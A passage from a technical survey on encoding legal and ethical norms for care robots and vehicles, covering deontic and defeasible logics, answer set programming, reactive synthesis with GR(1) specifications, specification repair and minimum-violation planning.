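Every run falls into exactly one of these classes, and the company's run falls into the last because it collects medical information without an order. The formulas keep some of the original example's imprecision. For instance, they set no deadline for destroying the data, and they don't require that it go unread before it is destroyed, a condition LTL could express with "until".

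Alechina and colleagues are right that LTL can express these norms, and Governatori concedes that his paradox defeats one translation, not the whole logic. His stronger objection is that someone who writes such formulas has already done the legal reasoning by hand. The three formulas contain no permissions. They replace "permitted to collect personal information" with $C$, because in this act only a court order gives that permission. If parliament made consent a further ground for collecting personal information, an engineer would also have to change the part about medical information, even though the amendment doesn't mention it. In a logic with permissions, the engineer would add one rule, and the consequence for medical information would follow.

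### Chisholm's puzzle

Standard deontic logic, the oldest system with operators for obligation and permission, does no better with broken duties. It adds three principles to ordinary logic: every logical truth is obligatory; $O(\varphi \to \psi)$ and $O\varphi$ together imply $O\psi$; and nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, $O\varphi \to \neg O\neg\varphi$. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 what goes wrong, with four sentences:

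1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. If he goes, he ought to tell them that he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them that he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The sentences are consistent, and none follows from the others. If $g$ stands for "he goes" and $t$ for "he tells them", a natural translation is $O\,g$, $O(g \to t)$, $\neg g \to O\,\neg t$ and $\neg g$. The first two formulas imply $O\,t$ and the last two imply $O\,\neg t$, so the translation is contradictory.

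Changing the translation replaces this problem with another. If sentence 2 becomes $g \to O\,t$, it follows from sentence 4, because an implication with a false condition is always true. Engesser and Ciabattoni say this is why ordinary implication represents conditional norms poorly. If sentence 3 becomes $O(\neg g \to \neg t)$, it follows from sentence 1 and no longer implies anything about what Jones should do once he has stayed at home.

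This happens because the logic defines "obligatory" as true in every ideal world, where everyone does everything they should. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a town that bans dogs but requires a fence around any house with a dog. Houses without dogs must not have fences. Ideal worlds contain no dogs and therefore no fences, so the logic cannot oblige a dog owner to build one. Handling this case requires a ranking in which a house with a dog and a fence is worse than one with neither, but better than one with a dog and no fence.

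Preference-based logics provide such rankings. In these logics, $O(\psi \mid \varphi)$ means that $\psi$ holds in the best worlds where $\varphi$ holds, so Jones's duty not to announce himself concerns only the best worlds in which he stays at home. According to *Dyadic obligations* (2024), these logics became a landmark because they handle both exceptions and broken duties. Engesser and Ciabattoni point out that these logics have difficulty with *factual detachment*, the step from a conditional duty and an observed fact to a duty that applies now. A robot has to take this step every time it receives new sensor data.

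### Defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible deontic logic (DDL) makes detachment its basic operation. A DDL theory consists of facts, rules and a superiority relation. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) sets out how the logic treats obligation and permission. The table includes strict rules, which that paper omits for simplicity but *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* lists among the standard parts.

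| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Something given as true | $\mathit{smoke}$ |
| Strict rule, $\to$ | The conclusion always follows | $\neg\mathit{responsive} \to \neg\mathit{assents}$ |
| Defeasible rule, $\Rightarrow_O$ or $\Rightarrow_P$ | An obligation or permission normally follows | $\mathit{smoke} \Rightarrow_O \mathit{call}$ |
| Defeater, $\leadsto$ | Blocks the opposite conclusion but supports none | $\mathit{falseAlarm} \leadsto \neg\mathit{call}$ |
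| Superiority, $r_2 > r_1$ | $r_2$ wins if the two rules conflict | A refusal of help outweighs the duty to call |
| Compensation, $a \otimes b$ | $a$ is obligatory; if that duty is broken, $b$ is | Call, or else sound the siren |

A defeater here is a kind of rule, narrower than the "unless" conditions of SLEEC rules. The operator $\otimes$ creates a new duty, whereas Governatori's temporal version describes a run.

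Unless the facts already settle the matter, DDL proves that $q$ is obligatory when two conditions hold:

1. Some obligation rule for $q$ is *applicable*. The facts in its condition are given, and the logic has already proved any duties mentioned there. If $q$ comes later in a chain such as $a \otimes q$, then $a$ must be obligatory and unfulfilled.
2. Every rule for $\neg q$ either fails to apply or loses to a stronger applicable rule for $q$. Only an obligation rule can defeat a permission or a defeater.

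The following four rules, simplified from those for ALMI, contain an exception and a repair duty:

$$
\begin{aligned}
r_1:&\ \mathit{fall} \Rightarrow_O \mathit{call}\\
r_2:&\ \mathit{fall}, \neg\mathit{assents}, \mathit{responsive} \Rightarrow_O \neg\mathit{call}\\
r_3:&\ \mathit{smoke} \Rightarrow_O \mathit{call} \otimes \mathit{siren}\\
r_4:&\ O\,\mathit{call} \Rightarrow_O \mathit{unlock}
\end{aligned}
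$$

The superiority relation is $r_2 > r_1$ and $r_3 > r_2$. A conscious user's refusal overrides the duty to call after a fall, but a fire overrides the refusal. Rule $r_4$ makes the robot unlock the front door whenever it has a duty to call, so that the emergency crew can get in.

Suppose the user has fallen and refuses help, the smoke alarm sounds, and the two minutes pass without a call because the phone link is down. The facts are $\mathit{fall}$, $\neg\mathit{assents}$, $\mathit{responsive}$, $\mathit{smoke}$ and $\neg\mathit{call}$. The derivation of the duty to sound the siren runs as follows:

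1. Rule $r_3$ applies because $\mathit{smoke}$ is a fact, so there is a case for $O\,\mathit{call}$.
2. The only rule against calling is $r_2$. It also applies, but $r_3 > r_2$, so the logic proves $O\,\mathit{call}$.
3. The facts include $\neg\mathit{call}$. The robot has broken its duty, and $O\,\mathit{call}$ remains true.
4. This violation makes $r_3$ applicable to its next element, $\mathit{siren}$. No rule opposes it, so the logic proves $O\,\mathit{siren}$.

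Rule $r_4$ also gives $O\,\mathit{unlock}$, because the duty to call is still in force.

Without the smoke, $r_2$ defeats $r_1$, and the robot must not call. Although $\neg\mathit{call}$ is still a fact, the robot has no duty to sound the siren, because it has not broken a duty to call. Under a plain rule such as "if you have not called, sound the siren", the user's refusal would have triggered the siren.

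If engineers leave out the priority $r_3 > r_2$, the rules for and against calling cancel each other. DDL then proves neither duty, and it doesn't prove the duties to sound the siren and unlock the door either. The robot may do nothing during a fire, and no error message appears.

Using the operator $\otimes$ also involves a legal judgement about whether a later act makes up for a breach. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, a customer must pay an invoice within seven days, or else pay with 5 per cent interest, or else with 10 per cent. A customer who pays with 10 per cent interest has complied if a single $\otimes$ chain represents the contract, but has broken two clauses if each penalty has its own rule. For the robot, a chain means that the siren makes up for the missed call. A panel that rejects this can write the repair as a separate rule, $\mathit{smoke}, O\,\mathit{call},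 \neg\mathit{call} \Rightarrow_O \mathit{siren}$, which leaves the missed call on record as a violation.

Finally, this version of DDL does not represent time. It treats a duty as broken whenever the facts don't show that it was fulfilled, so if the engineer ran it the moment the alarm sounded, it would require the siren before the robot had time to dial. Something outside the logic has to track deadlines.

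In return, reasoning time grows only linearly with the size of the theory, so a robot can repeat the whole derivation whenever its sensor readings change.

### Answer set programming with weak constraints

DDL settles conflicts by comparing rules, but it cannot add up several small duties and weigh them against a large one. Answer set programming (ASP) can do this. In ASP, a solver searches for sets of conclusions, called answer sets, that satisfy a program's rules. A *weak constraint* is a rule that an answer set may break, but each violation adds a penalty with a weight and a level. The solver minimises the total weight at the highest level before moving to the next.

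Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, encode norms this way. In one of their examples, a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child needs to go to hospital. Failing to help the child carries a penalty at level 3, and failing to meet the friend carries one at level 2. A hard constraint rules out doing both, so in the best answer set she helps the child. Within a level, weights can add up, so three duties of weight 1 together balance one of weight 3.

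The encoding handles broken duties less naturally. It excludes any answer set in which an action is obligatory but the agent doesn't take it. If ALMI cannot call, the answer set therefore contains a penalty in place of the duty to call. The repair duty then depends on the missing call, whatever the reason for it, so the engineer has to copy every exception to the original duty into the repair. Hatschka and colleagues meet this problem with rules that ban fences around cottages, require any fence to be white, and allow fences by the sea. They have to add the seaside exception to the constraint about white paint too, or owners of seaside cottages would have to paint their fences white. In DDL, $\otimes$ applies the exceptions to the repair automatically.

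Finding the best answer set can take exponential time, though solvers are often fast in practice. Hatschka and colleagues used their encoding to filter the moves of an agent that plays Pac-Man under ethical rules. It performed about as well as an earlier DDL version, and they considered its results ethically preferable.

### Compiling rules to propositional logic

SLEEC rules already contain their exceptions, so they may not need a special logic at all. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate them into ordinary propositional logic. They read "$\varphi$ unless $\psi$" as "if not $\psi$, then $\varphi$", which leaves open what happens when $\psi$ is true. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" doesn't stop her from joining remotely. The phrase "in which case" fills this gap. The curtain rule from the previous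 section becomes

$$(a \wedge d \to o) \wedge (a \wedge \neg d \wedge \neg h \to n \wedge s) \wedge (a \wedge \neg d \wedge h \to o),$$

where $a$ means that the user asks, $d$ that the user is dressed and $h$ that the user is highly distressed. The variables $o$, $n$ and $s$ stand for the obligations to open the curtains, not to open them, and to explain why. If the user asks while undressed and calm, a standard solver derives $n$ and $s$, which the robot can pass to its planner.

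Translating a rule increases its length at most quadratically. Deciding whether a set of rules implies an obligation is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A fast method exists if every condition is a negated variable and every obligation is an unnegated one, but few real rules have this form.

The solver treats $o$ and $n$ as unrelated variables, so it can derive duties both to open the curtains and to keep them closed without detecting a conflict, unless an engineer adds a formula that rules this out. This simple approach also cannot rank one rule above another or express deadlines.

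The position of the brackets also matters when a rule has two exceptions. Troquard and colleagues nest the exceptions, so the second counts only if the first holds. The firefighting drone's alarm rule has a first exception for a person nearby and a second for air hotter than 35 °C. At 40 °C with nobody nearby, the nested version requires the alarm, but Getir Yaman and colleagues' language does not. Troquard and colleagues mention a different bracketing that gives the same result as that language.

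Engesser and Ciabattoni keep the deontic operators but restrict them enough that reasoning reduces to propositional logic. A duty can concern only a single fact or another norm, not a choice between alternatives. This blocks Ross's paradox, where in standard deontic logic a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail or burn it, which burning it would fulfil. The same thing can be both obligatory and forbidden without a contradiction, and one duty can depend on another, as in $r_4$. Checking whether a set of norms is consistent is NP-complete. Under certain conditions, engineers can find the action with the least serious violations using existing solvers for weighted MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying the most important formulas when they cannot all be true.

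### Utilitarian logics of action

Unlike the logics above, which start from rules, the utilitarian "sees to it that" logics that the philosopher John Horty developed start from the value of outcomes. They represent time as a tree of possible futures and give each future a value. In the simplest case, an agent ought to see to it that $\varphi$ if all its best available actions guarantee $\varphi$. Because the actions must guarantee $\varphi$, this definition separates what the robot brings about from what would have happened anyway. After a broken duty, the agent compares the futures that are still open, so repair duties need no separate operator. But someone has to assign the values, and a statute doesn't contain them. Reasoning about several agents also takes much more computation than in DDL. Expected Act Utilitarianism adapts the approach to MDPs by using expected values.

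### Connecting the logic to synthesis

A synthesis algorithm needs to know which traces are acceptable, whereas most of these logics determine which duties hold in a given situation.

| Logic | Exceptions | Broken duties | Cost of reasoning | Use in synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | Written into each formula | Written as patterns of violation and repair | Checking a model takes time linear in the model, exponential in the formula | Controller and MDP algorithms accept it directly |
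| DDL | Superiority | $\otimes$ | Linear in the theory | A planner queries it, or it labels the model's states |
| ASP with weak constraints | Conditions and levels | Extra constraints | Exponential in the worst case | The solver chooses an action or filters a planner's choices |
| Compiled SLEEC rules | Built into each rule | Extra variables | coNP-complete | A planner receives the current duties as goals |
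| Utilitarian logics | Follow from the values | Follow from the remaining futures | High with several agents | A variant works on MDPs |

Engineers can combine the strengths of DDL and LTL by using an old device from deontic logic, which Alechina and colleagues describe in a survey for the Journal of Applied Logics' *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018). The device is an atom $\mathit{Viol}$, which is true wherever a norm is broken, so "$p$ is obligatory" is read as "$\neg p$ implies $\mathit{Viol}$". Engineers can then use DDL to work out the duties in every state of the model and add the label $\mathit{Viol}$ where the robot breaks one. The synthesis algorithm needs only a short temporal formula, such as $\mathcal{G}\,\neg\mathit{Viol}$, or one that requires a repair after each violation. The states must record enough history to show which duties are still open.

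With this method, the algorithm can prove that its controller satisfies the formula throughout the model, but any change to the rules requires relabelling the states and recomputing the controller. Alternatively, the planner can query DDL while the robot is running, as in Waldner and colleagues' experiment with the robot arm. A new rule then takes effect at the next query, but the planner checks compliance only as far ahead as it plans, so the robot may reach a state where every available action breaks a duty.

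## Synthesising a controller that keeps the rules whatever the environment does

*Reactive synthesis* keeps a robot out of such dead ends by working out in advance how it could respond to everything that might happen. It treats the problem as a game between the system, which chooses the robot's moves, and the environment, which chooses everything else, such as what people do, which alarms sound and whether the phone link works. The two take turns for ever, and the system wins if the resulting trace satisfies the specification. A controller is a *winning strategy* if it wins against every strategy of the environment, and a specification is realisable if such a strategy exists.

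Treating a patient in a care home as the robot's opponent covers everything the patient might do, including behaviour to which no one can assign a probability. This does not mean that the patient is trying to make the robot break its rules.

### The safety game

The simplest version is the safety game, which the system wins if it never reaches an unsafe state. It suits prohibitions, and the algorithm has four steps:

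1. Mark every state that violates a rule.
2. Examine each unmarked state. If the environment can answer every move of the system in a way that leads to a marked state, mark this state too.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.
4. In each unmarked state, keep every move after which no answer leads to a marked state, and discard the others.

In symbols, let $f(s,u,e)$ be the state that follows $s$ when the system makes move $u$ and the environment answers with $e$. Let $L_0$ be the set of violating states. Each round computes

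$$L_{k+1} = L_k \cup \{\, s \mid \text{for every } u \text{ there is an } e \text{ with } f(s,u,e) \in L_k \,\}.$$

$L_k$ contains the states from which the environment can force a violation within $k$ turns. There are finitely many states, and every round except the last adds at least one to the set, so the algorithm must stop. From any state that remains unmarked, the system has a move that leads only to unmarked states, so it can keep making such moves for ever.

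### A robot at a doorway

Suppose a care robot carries meals from room A to room B through a doorway two cells long, D1 and D2. A patient is either away from the doorway, near it, or in it. After each move of the robot, the patient stays put or moves one step, so a patient who is away needs at least two turns to reach the doorway. The only rule is that the robot and the patient must never be in the doorway together. The robot has four possible positions and the patient has three, which gives 12 states.

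The algorithm starts by marking the two states in which they share the doorway. It then looks for states from which the robot cannot avoid these two. The risky ones are those where the robot is in the doorway and the patient is near. If the robot is in D1 and waits or advances, the patient can walk in on it, but it can reverse into A. If it is in D2, it can go on to B. In both rooms it can simply wait. The round marks nothing new, so 2 of the 12 states lose, and the algorithm keeps these moves:

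| Robot in | Patient away | Patient near | Patient in the doorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | wait, go to D1 | wait | wait |
| D1 | back to A, wait, go to D2 | back to A | lost |
| D2 | back to D1, wait, go to B | go to B | lost |
| B | wait, back to D2 | wait | wait |

The robot can cross when the patient stays away for two turns in a row. On the first turn the robot enters D1, and on the second it moves to D2, from where it reaches B even if the patient then comes near. If the patient comes near while the robot is in D1, the robot has to go back and try again.

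Now suppose the care home bans reversing, because the robot cannot see people behind it. In D1 with the patient near, waiting and advancing both leave the robot in the doorway when the patient walks in, so the algorithm marks this state as well. The next round adds nothing, leaving 3 losing states. A robot that leaves A while the patient is away may find the patient near on its next turn, so entering D1 is no longer safe. Because the only route to B goes through D1, the safe controller waits in A for ever, which provably keeps the rule but means that the robot never delivers a meal.

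### Permissive controllers and supervisory control

A controller keeps the rule as long as it picks only moves listed in the table, and any other move lets the patient force a violation. Such a table is called a *maximally permissive* strategy because it allows every safe move. Many shields work this way, leaving another component, such as a route planner or a learned policy, free to choose among the safe moves.

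When the rules change, the engineer has to recompute the table by running the algorithm again on the whole model. Deleting moves can turn a safe state into a losing one, and the states leading to it can then become losing too. For example, if the engineer added the ban on reversing by only deleting the reversing moves from the old table, the robot could still enter D1 from A and be stuck there when the patient comes near.

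Control engineers developed a closely related method, *supervisory control*, in the 1980s, starting with the work of Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham. They describe a machine by its events and separate the controllable ones, such as the robot's moves, from the uncontrollable ones, such as the patient's. A supervisor may disable only controllable events, and should disable as little as possible while keeping the machine safe. It must usually also be *non-blocking*, which means that from every state the machine reaches, some sequence of events still leads to its goal.

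The reversing robot passes this test because from every safe state it could reach B if the patient kept away for long enough. The robot that cannot reverse fails because its only safe behaviour in A is to wait. Non-blocking requires only that B stay reachable, so the reversing robot's supervisor also permits it to wait in A forever. A specification that the robot must eventually arrive is stronger, but it has no maximally permissive strategy, because the robot may wait for any finite number of turns but not forever, and a list of permitted moves for each state cannot express that.

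### Checking only the next action

A robot that meets a new norm while running may not have time to solve the game before it acts. *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015) therefore defines an agent that checks only its next action. The agent takes the action it would have chosen anyway if that action is lawful. Otherwise it takes any lawful action, which may be to wait, and if there is none, it stops. A new norm takes effect at the next step.

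An agent of this kind always complies *weakly*, meaning that every step it takes other than stopping obeys the norms. But stopping can itself breach a norm. In van Riemsdijk and colleagues' example, the family requires a care robot to leave the patient's room as soon as they enter, and the physician requires the robot to hold a device as soon as the physician asks. If both happen at once, the robot stops and breaches both requirements. *Strong* compliance rules this out by requiring every step on every trace to obey the norms, including steps on which the agent does nothing.

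Some agents cannot comply strongly with some norms, and the paper proves exactly when. An agent complies strongly if and only if it never reaches a state in conflict, where all its lawful ways forward are blocked. A conflict can arise in three ways:

- The norms require an action that the agent cannot perform.
- They require and forbid the same action.
- They require two different actions at once, as the family and the physician do.

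Van Riemsdijk and colleagues also identify norms that are safe for any agent of this kind. Bans on the agent's own actions are safe because it can always wait. Duties are safe if they never arise together and arise only when the agent can fulfil them. Norms of the form "do this before that" are also safe, although an agent can comply with them by waiting forever.

The doorway rule is not in the safe class, although it looks like a plain ban, because it forbids a state of affairs that the patient helps to bring about rather than an action of the robot. A robot without reverse that checked only its own next action would detect no violation in entering D1 while the patient was away. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues leave the actions of others to later work. The safety game accounts for them by treating states in conflict as violations and working backwards to find every state from which the robot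 could no longer avoid a violation.

### Goals and assumptions about the environment

To make the reversing robot deliver its meals, the engineer adds the goal of reaching B. The specification is then unrealisable, because a patient could stand near the doorway forever and keep the robot in A. Few patients would do that, so the engineer adds an *assumption* about the environment, and the specification becomes an implication: if the assumption holds, the robot reaches B.

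The robot can guarantee that it will eventually cross if the engineer assumes that the patient is infinitely often away for two turns in a row. It only has to enter D1 every time it sees the patient away. Assuming only that the patient is away infinitely often is too weak, because the patient could walk up whenever the robot enters D1 and leave whenever it retreats. This behaviour satisfies the assumption, but the robot never gets past D1.

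Assumptions and goals of this kind are the core of a widely used fragment of LTL, generalised reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1). Its main condition is

$$\mathcal{G}\mathcal{F}\,a_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \mathcal{G}\mathcal{F}\,a_m \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{G}\mathcal{F}\,g_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \mathcal{G}\mathcal{F}\,g_n,$$

where $\mathcal{G}\mathcal{F}$ means "again and again, without end", each $a_i$ is an assumption about the environment and each $g_j$ is a guarantee that the system must provide. For a robot that shuttles between the rooms, the guarantees are being in A and being in B. A GR(1) specification also contains starting conditions and step-by-step rules for both players, such as "the patient moves at most one step" and "never share the doorway".

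The definition of realisability affects when the system must obey its step-by-step rules. Under the strict definition, which Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) use in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, the system must obey its rules at every step for as long as the environment has satisfied its assumptions up to then. A plain implication would let the system break its rules at one step if it could be sure that the environment would break an assumption at a later one.

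### What the computation costs

Synthesis for unrestricted LTL takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, a result Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner published in 1989. The usual method first translates the formula into a deterministic automaton, which serves as the game board. According to *Towards the Usage of Window Counting Constraints* (2025), the number of states in this automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the specification, which makes the method impractical for many applications. A bound of the form $2^{2^n}$ already reaches about four billion at $n = 5$.

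GR(1) avoids this step because its formulas describe the game board directly. The algorithm repeats one basic operation, $\mathrm{pre}(X)$, which returns the states where the system has a move after which every answer lands in $X$. The winning states are

$$\nu Z \bigwedge_{j} \mu Y \bigvee_{i} \nu X \;\big[\, (g_j \wedge \mathrm{pre}(Z)) \,\vee\, \mathrm{pre}(Y) \,\vee\, (\neg a_i \wedge \mathrm{pre}(X)) \,\big].$$

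The symbol $\nu$ means "start with all states and shrink the set until it stops changing", and $\mu$ means "start with none and grow it". For each guarantee $g_j$, a state wins if the system has achieved $g_j$ there and can move to a winning state, if it can move one step closer to $g_j$, or if it can remain where some assumption $a_i$ is false until the environment makes it true. At the doorway, the robot is in the second case when it crosses to B and in the third when it waits in A. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) describes this as a triply nested fixpoint that needs only a quadratic number of these operations.

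The running time is therefore polynomial in the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of facts the model records, since each new yes-or-no fact doubles it. Deadlines also add states. On a one-minute clock, ALMI's two-minute deadline after a smoke alarm needs a counter with three values, its four-minute deadline after a fall needs five, and the one-minute ban on calling needs two. Together, these counters can multiply the number of states by 30, even before the model includes the robot's location.

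### Winning for the wrong reason

A controller can satisfy an implication by making its condition false. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) gives the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that must visit every room again and again, provided that every door opens again and again. If the robot stands next to a door for ever and blocks it, the assumption is false and the robot has met its specification without cleaning anything. A care robot might do the same by parking in a doorway that the engineer assumed the patient would use.

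The controller also has no obligations once an assumption fails, even if the controller didn't cause the failure. If one door is permanently locked, the robot may ignore all the other rooms. Because the doors are the opponent in this game, the algorithm has to allow for a door that opens when the robot is far away and shuts as it approaches, like the patient who walks up each time the robot enters D1.

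Krishna and colleagues deal with all three problems together. Before the robot starts, their program computes one strategy for each subset of the assumptions, so a robot with three doors has a library of eight. Each strategy achieves as many guarantees as it can when only the assumptions in its subset hold, without preventing the environment from fulfilling the others. While the robot runs, a monitor gives each assumption a score, which returns to 1 whenever the door is open and decays while it stays shut. The decay slows with each opening, so the robot tends to wait longer for a door that has opened often. The robot picks strategies at random, favouring those that fit the scores. In simulation, it settled on the right strategy in an average of 72 to 274 steps, depending on the benchmark.

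The proof that it does so assumes that the environment is not hostile. This means that the robot's actions must not affect which assumptions come true, as long as it obstructs nothing, and that the gaps between one opening and the next must stay bounded. These conditions are reasonable for doors, but less so for a patient who comes or goes out of curiosity about the robot or fear of it.

The computation can take a long time even for small models. The game graphs had between 12 and 54 positions and two or three assumptions and guarantees each. Computing the library took from 3.9 seconds to 2,786.5 seconds (about 46 minutes), not counting the translation of the formulas into automata. An older method, adapted to solve the same problem, failed to finish the hardest case within an hour. This problem is harder than ordinary GR(1) synthesis, so these times are a poor guide to how long ordinary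 synthesis takes, but they show how much more computation a modest improvement in behaviour can require.

### Repairing a specification that no controller can satisfy

When a GR(1) specification is unrealisable, the environment has a *counter-strategy*, a way of behaving that makes every controller violate the specification. This is more useful to an engineer than knowing only that no controller exists, because it shows what goes wrong. In the counter-strategy for the repaired ALMI rules, the fall detector keeps sending reports, which renew the ban on calling until the deadline set by the smoke alarm has passed.

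An engineer can respond by changing the machine, the assumptions or the rules. The robot that may not reverse shows how much the choice matters:

- **Machine:** fit a rear sensor, so that the care home can lift its ban on reversing.
- **Assumption:** suppose that the patient never enters the doorway while the robot is in it.
- **Rule:** let the two share the doorway as long as the robot stands still.

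The new assumption is easy to add, and with it the robot can enter whenever the patient is not in the doorway. But it makes the patient, rather than the robot, responsible for keeping the two apart, and the patient may be confused and has not agreed to this. Georgescu and colleagues warn more generally that engineers may choose assumptions that make a controller possible instead of ones that describe the world. For ALMI, the engineers can more easily defend the assumption that reports of a fall arrive at least two minutes apart, because they can make it true by programming the detector to suppress repeats.

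An assumption may also fail after the system is in use, at which point the proof no longer covers anything the controller does. Georgescu and colleagues automate the repair. Their program takes the original specification and a recorded trace that breaks its assumptions, and then proceeds as follows:

1. It replaces each broken assumption with weaker ones that the trace satisfies.
2. It checks whether any of the resulting specifications is realisable. If so, it keeps all the original guarantees.
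3. If not, it takes the counter-strategy, extracts sample runs from it, and weakens the guarantees until these runs no longer count as violations.
4. It repeats the check, and at the end discards every repair that is worse than another.

The leading example is an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of two devices may use a shared connection. It must eventually grant every request, never grant both at once, and grant nothing while the connection is locked. The engineers assumed that the connection would never be locked, but this assumption proved false. An earlier repair method dropped both the assumption and the rule about locking, so the repaired arbiter could grant access to a locked connection. Weakening the assumption to either "the connection is unlocked again and again" or "nobody locks the connection while a device has access" keeps every guarantee.

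In all five of Georgescu and colleagues' case studies, which include a lift, a mine pump and traffic control, the program found a repair that kept every guarantee. A simpler program that could only delete formulas lost part of a guarantee in three of the five. The search is slow. For the mine pump, it went through 4,571 candidate specifications to arrive at one. Georgescu and colleagues recommend using the program to prepare repairs in advance, not while the system runs.

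Their ranking of repairs is open to dispute. Between two repairs with the same guarantees, they prefer the one with the stronger assumptions, because it stays closer to the original specification. They acknowledge that this seems to contradict the usual view that weaker assumptions are better because they let the controller work in more situations. For a rule that protects people, the usual view is safer. The new assumption may also be wrong, since a single trace shows only that the old one was. When two repairs sacrifice different guarantees, the ranking doesn't order them, so people have to choose. If the guarantees are norms, that is the same kind of decision as writing the rules.

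### Driving and robot navigation

In driving, the environment player controls every other road user, and the number of possible situations grows with each one. Bozga and Sifakis (2022), in *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems*, say that controller synthesis takes so much computation that its use is limited, and they replace the game with contracts. A central coordinator knows where every vehicle is. In each cycle it assigns each vehicle a stretch of free road ahead, and no two stretches overlap. The vehicle's contract is to stay within its stretch, which it can do by always driving slowly enough to brake before the end. The coordinator's contract is to find new stretches that don't overlap, provided that every vehicle has kept its contract. If both contracts hold in one cycle, they hold in the next, so the vehicles never collide.

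Traffic rules are expressed as limits on speed. A rule that requires a car to stop at a red light becomes a limit on the free road that the coordinator may assign to it. When the rules change, engineers have to revise how the coordinator assigns road, but they can keep the vehicles' own controllers as long as these satisfy their contract. The proof makes the strong assumption that all vehicles are under common control, so it does not cover a human driver who ignores the coordinator.

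In *A Control Architecture for Provably-Correct Autonomous Driving*, Aasi, Vasile and Belta (2021) allow a self-driving car 0.1 seconds per decision, which they call a common requirement for low-speed city driving. Their controller plans one second ahead, in ten steps. It solves an optimisation problem that has the traffic rules as constraints and uses a simplified model of the car, then simulates the solution with a detailed model to check that it still obeys the rules. If it does not, the controller tries small random variations, and if none of them works, it brakes fully. Planning with the simplified model and checking with the detailed one saves time. When they put the detailed model directly into a conventional controller, it made fewer than five decisions a second on average and became unstable.

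The controller is also fast because it leaves out the opponent. Aasi and colleagues assume that each nearby vehicle will hold its speed and direction for the next second, so the controller plans against a single future. At the doorway, a robot built this way would enter D1 whenever it saw the patient standing still and away, even if it could not reverse. Replanning every 0.1 seconds lets a car react to a surprise but does not prove that a lawful reaction will still exist. If none does, the car brakes fully, which Aasi and colleagues justify as what the law recommends to a driver who does not know what to do. On a busy road, though, a sudden stop may itself break a rule.

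The problem is easier still if only the vehicle moves. In *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Navigation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) use the model checker NuSMV, a verification tool, as a planner. They give it a grid map and the claim that no route reaches the goal while avoiding all obstacles. If the claim is false, NuSMV returns the shortest such route as a counterexample. An optimiser then computes the accelerations that make the vehicle follow the route. Parameshwaran and Wang report that computation times are comparable to those of ordinary path planners and that the method can also handle more complex goals, such as visiting several places in order.

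The planner produces a plan, not a strategy. For the doorway, the plan would be A, D1, D2, B, which is correct if the patient is away and stays away. If the patient moves, the vehicle has no instructions until someone updates the map and runs the planner again.

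## Planning when not every rule can be kept

Suppose a parked truck blocks the whole lane in a narrow street. A solid line separates the lane from oncoming traffic, and the law forbids drivers to cross it. A self-driving car that must keep every rule has to wait behind the truck until it moves. A specification that also requires the car to reach its destination is unrealisable, because nothing guarantees that the truck will ever move. Most human drivers would check that the oncoming lane was empty and drive round.

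Engineers can handle conflicts between rules by writing exceptions, but they would need one for every combination of rules that might conflict. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, call this cumbersome and often intractable. *Minimum-violation planning* settles conflicts during the drive instead. The planner scores how badly each possible plan breaks each rule, compares the plans by the rules' order of importance, and carries out the least bad one.

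### Comparing three plans

Say the car behind the truck has three options. It can wait, cross the line, or squeeze past on the inside, close to a pedestrian. A score of 0 means that a plan fully keeps a rule, and higher scores mean worse violations. The numbers are invented:

| Plan | Pedestrian clearance | Solid line | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
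| Squeeze past | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Under a strict, or *lexicographic*, order, the planner compares plans on the most important rule first and moves to the next rule only to break a tie. If the order is clearance, line, progress, the first rule eliminates squeezing past, the second eliminates crossing the line, and the car waits. If progress ranks above the line, the car crosses the line. If the planner instead adds the scores with equal weights, the totals are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and the car squeezes past the pedestrian, which is the least safe plan.

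Engineers can correct this by giving clearance a weight above 2, which gives crossing the lowest weighted total. But the right weight depends on the scene. Even with a weight of 10, the planner would choose squeezing past again if its clearance score were 0.03, since its total would be 0.3, against 0.4 for crossing. Halder and colleagues add that weights are easy to misinterpret and that a weighted sum can never select some compromises. For example, if three plans score (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) on two rules, no choice of weights gives the third plan the lowest total.

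Ranking rules in a strict order requires no weights, but the smallest difference on a higher rule then outweighs any difference on a lower one. If keeping off the centre line ranks above making progress, a blocked car will wait indefinitely rather than let a tyre touch the line. If the ranking is reversed, the car will swing far into the oncoming lane to save a second.

### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy generalised this approach in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). They define a rule as a function $r$ that assigns each possible outcome $x$ a number $r(x) \geq 0$, which measures how badly $x$ violates the rule. An outcome includes the movements of the car and everyone else in the scene.

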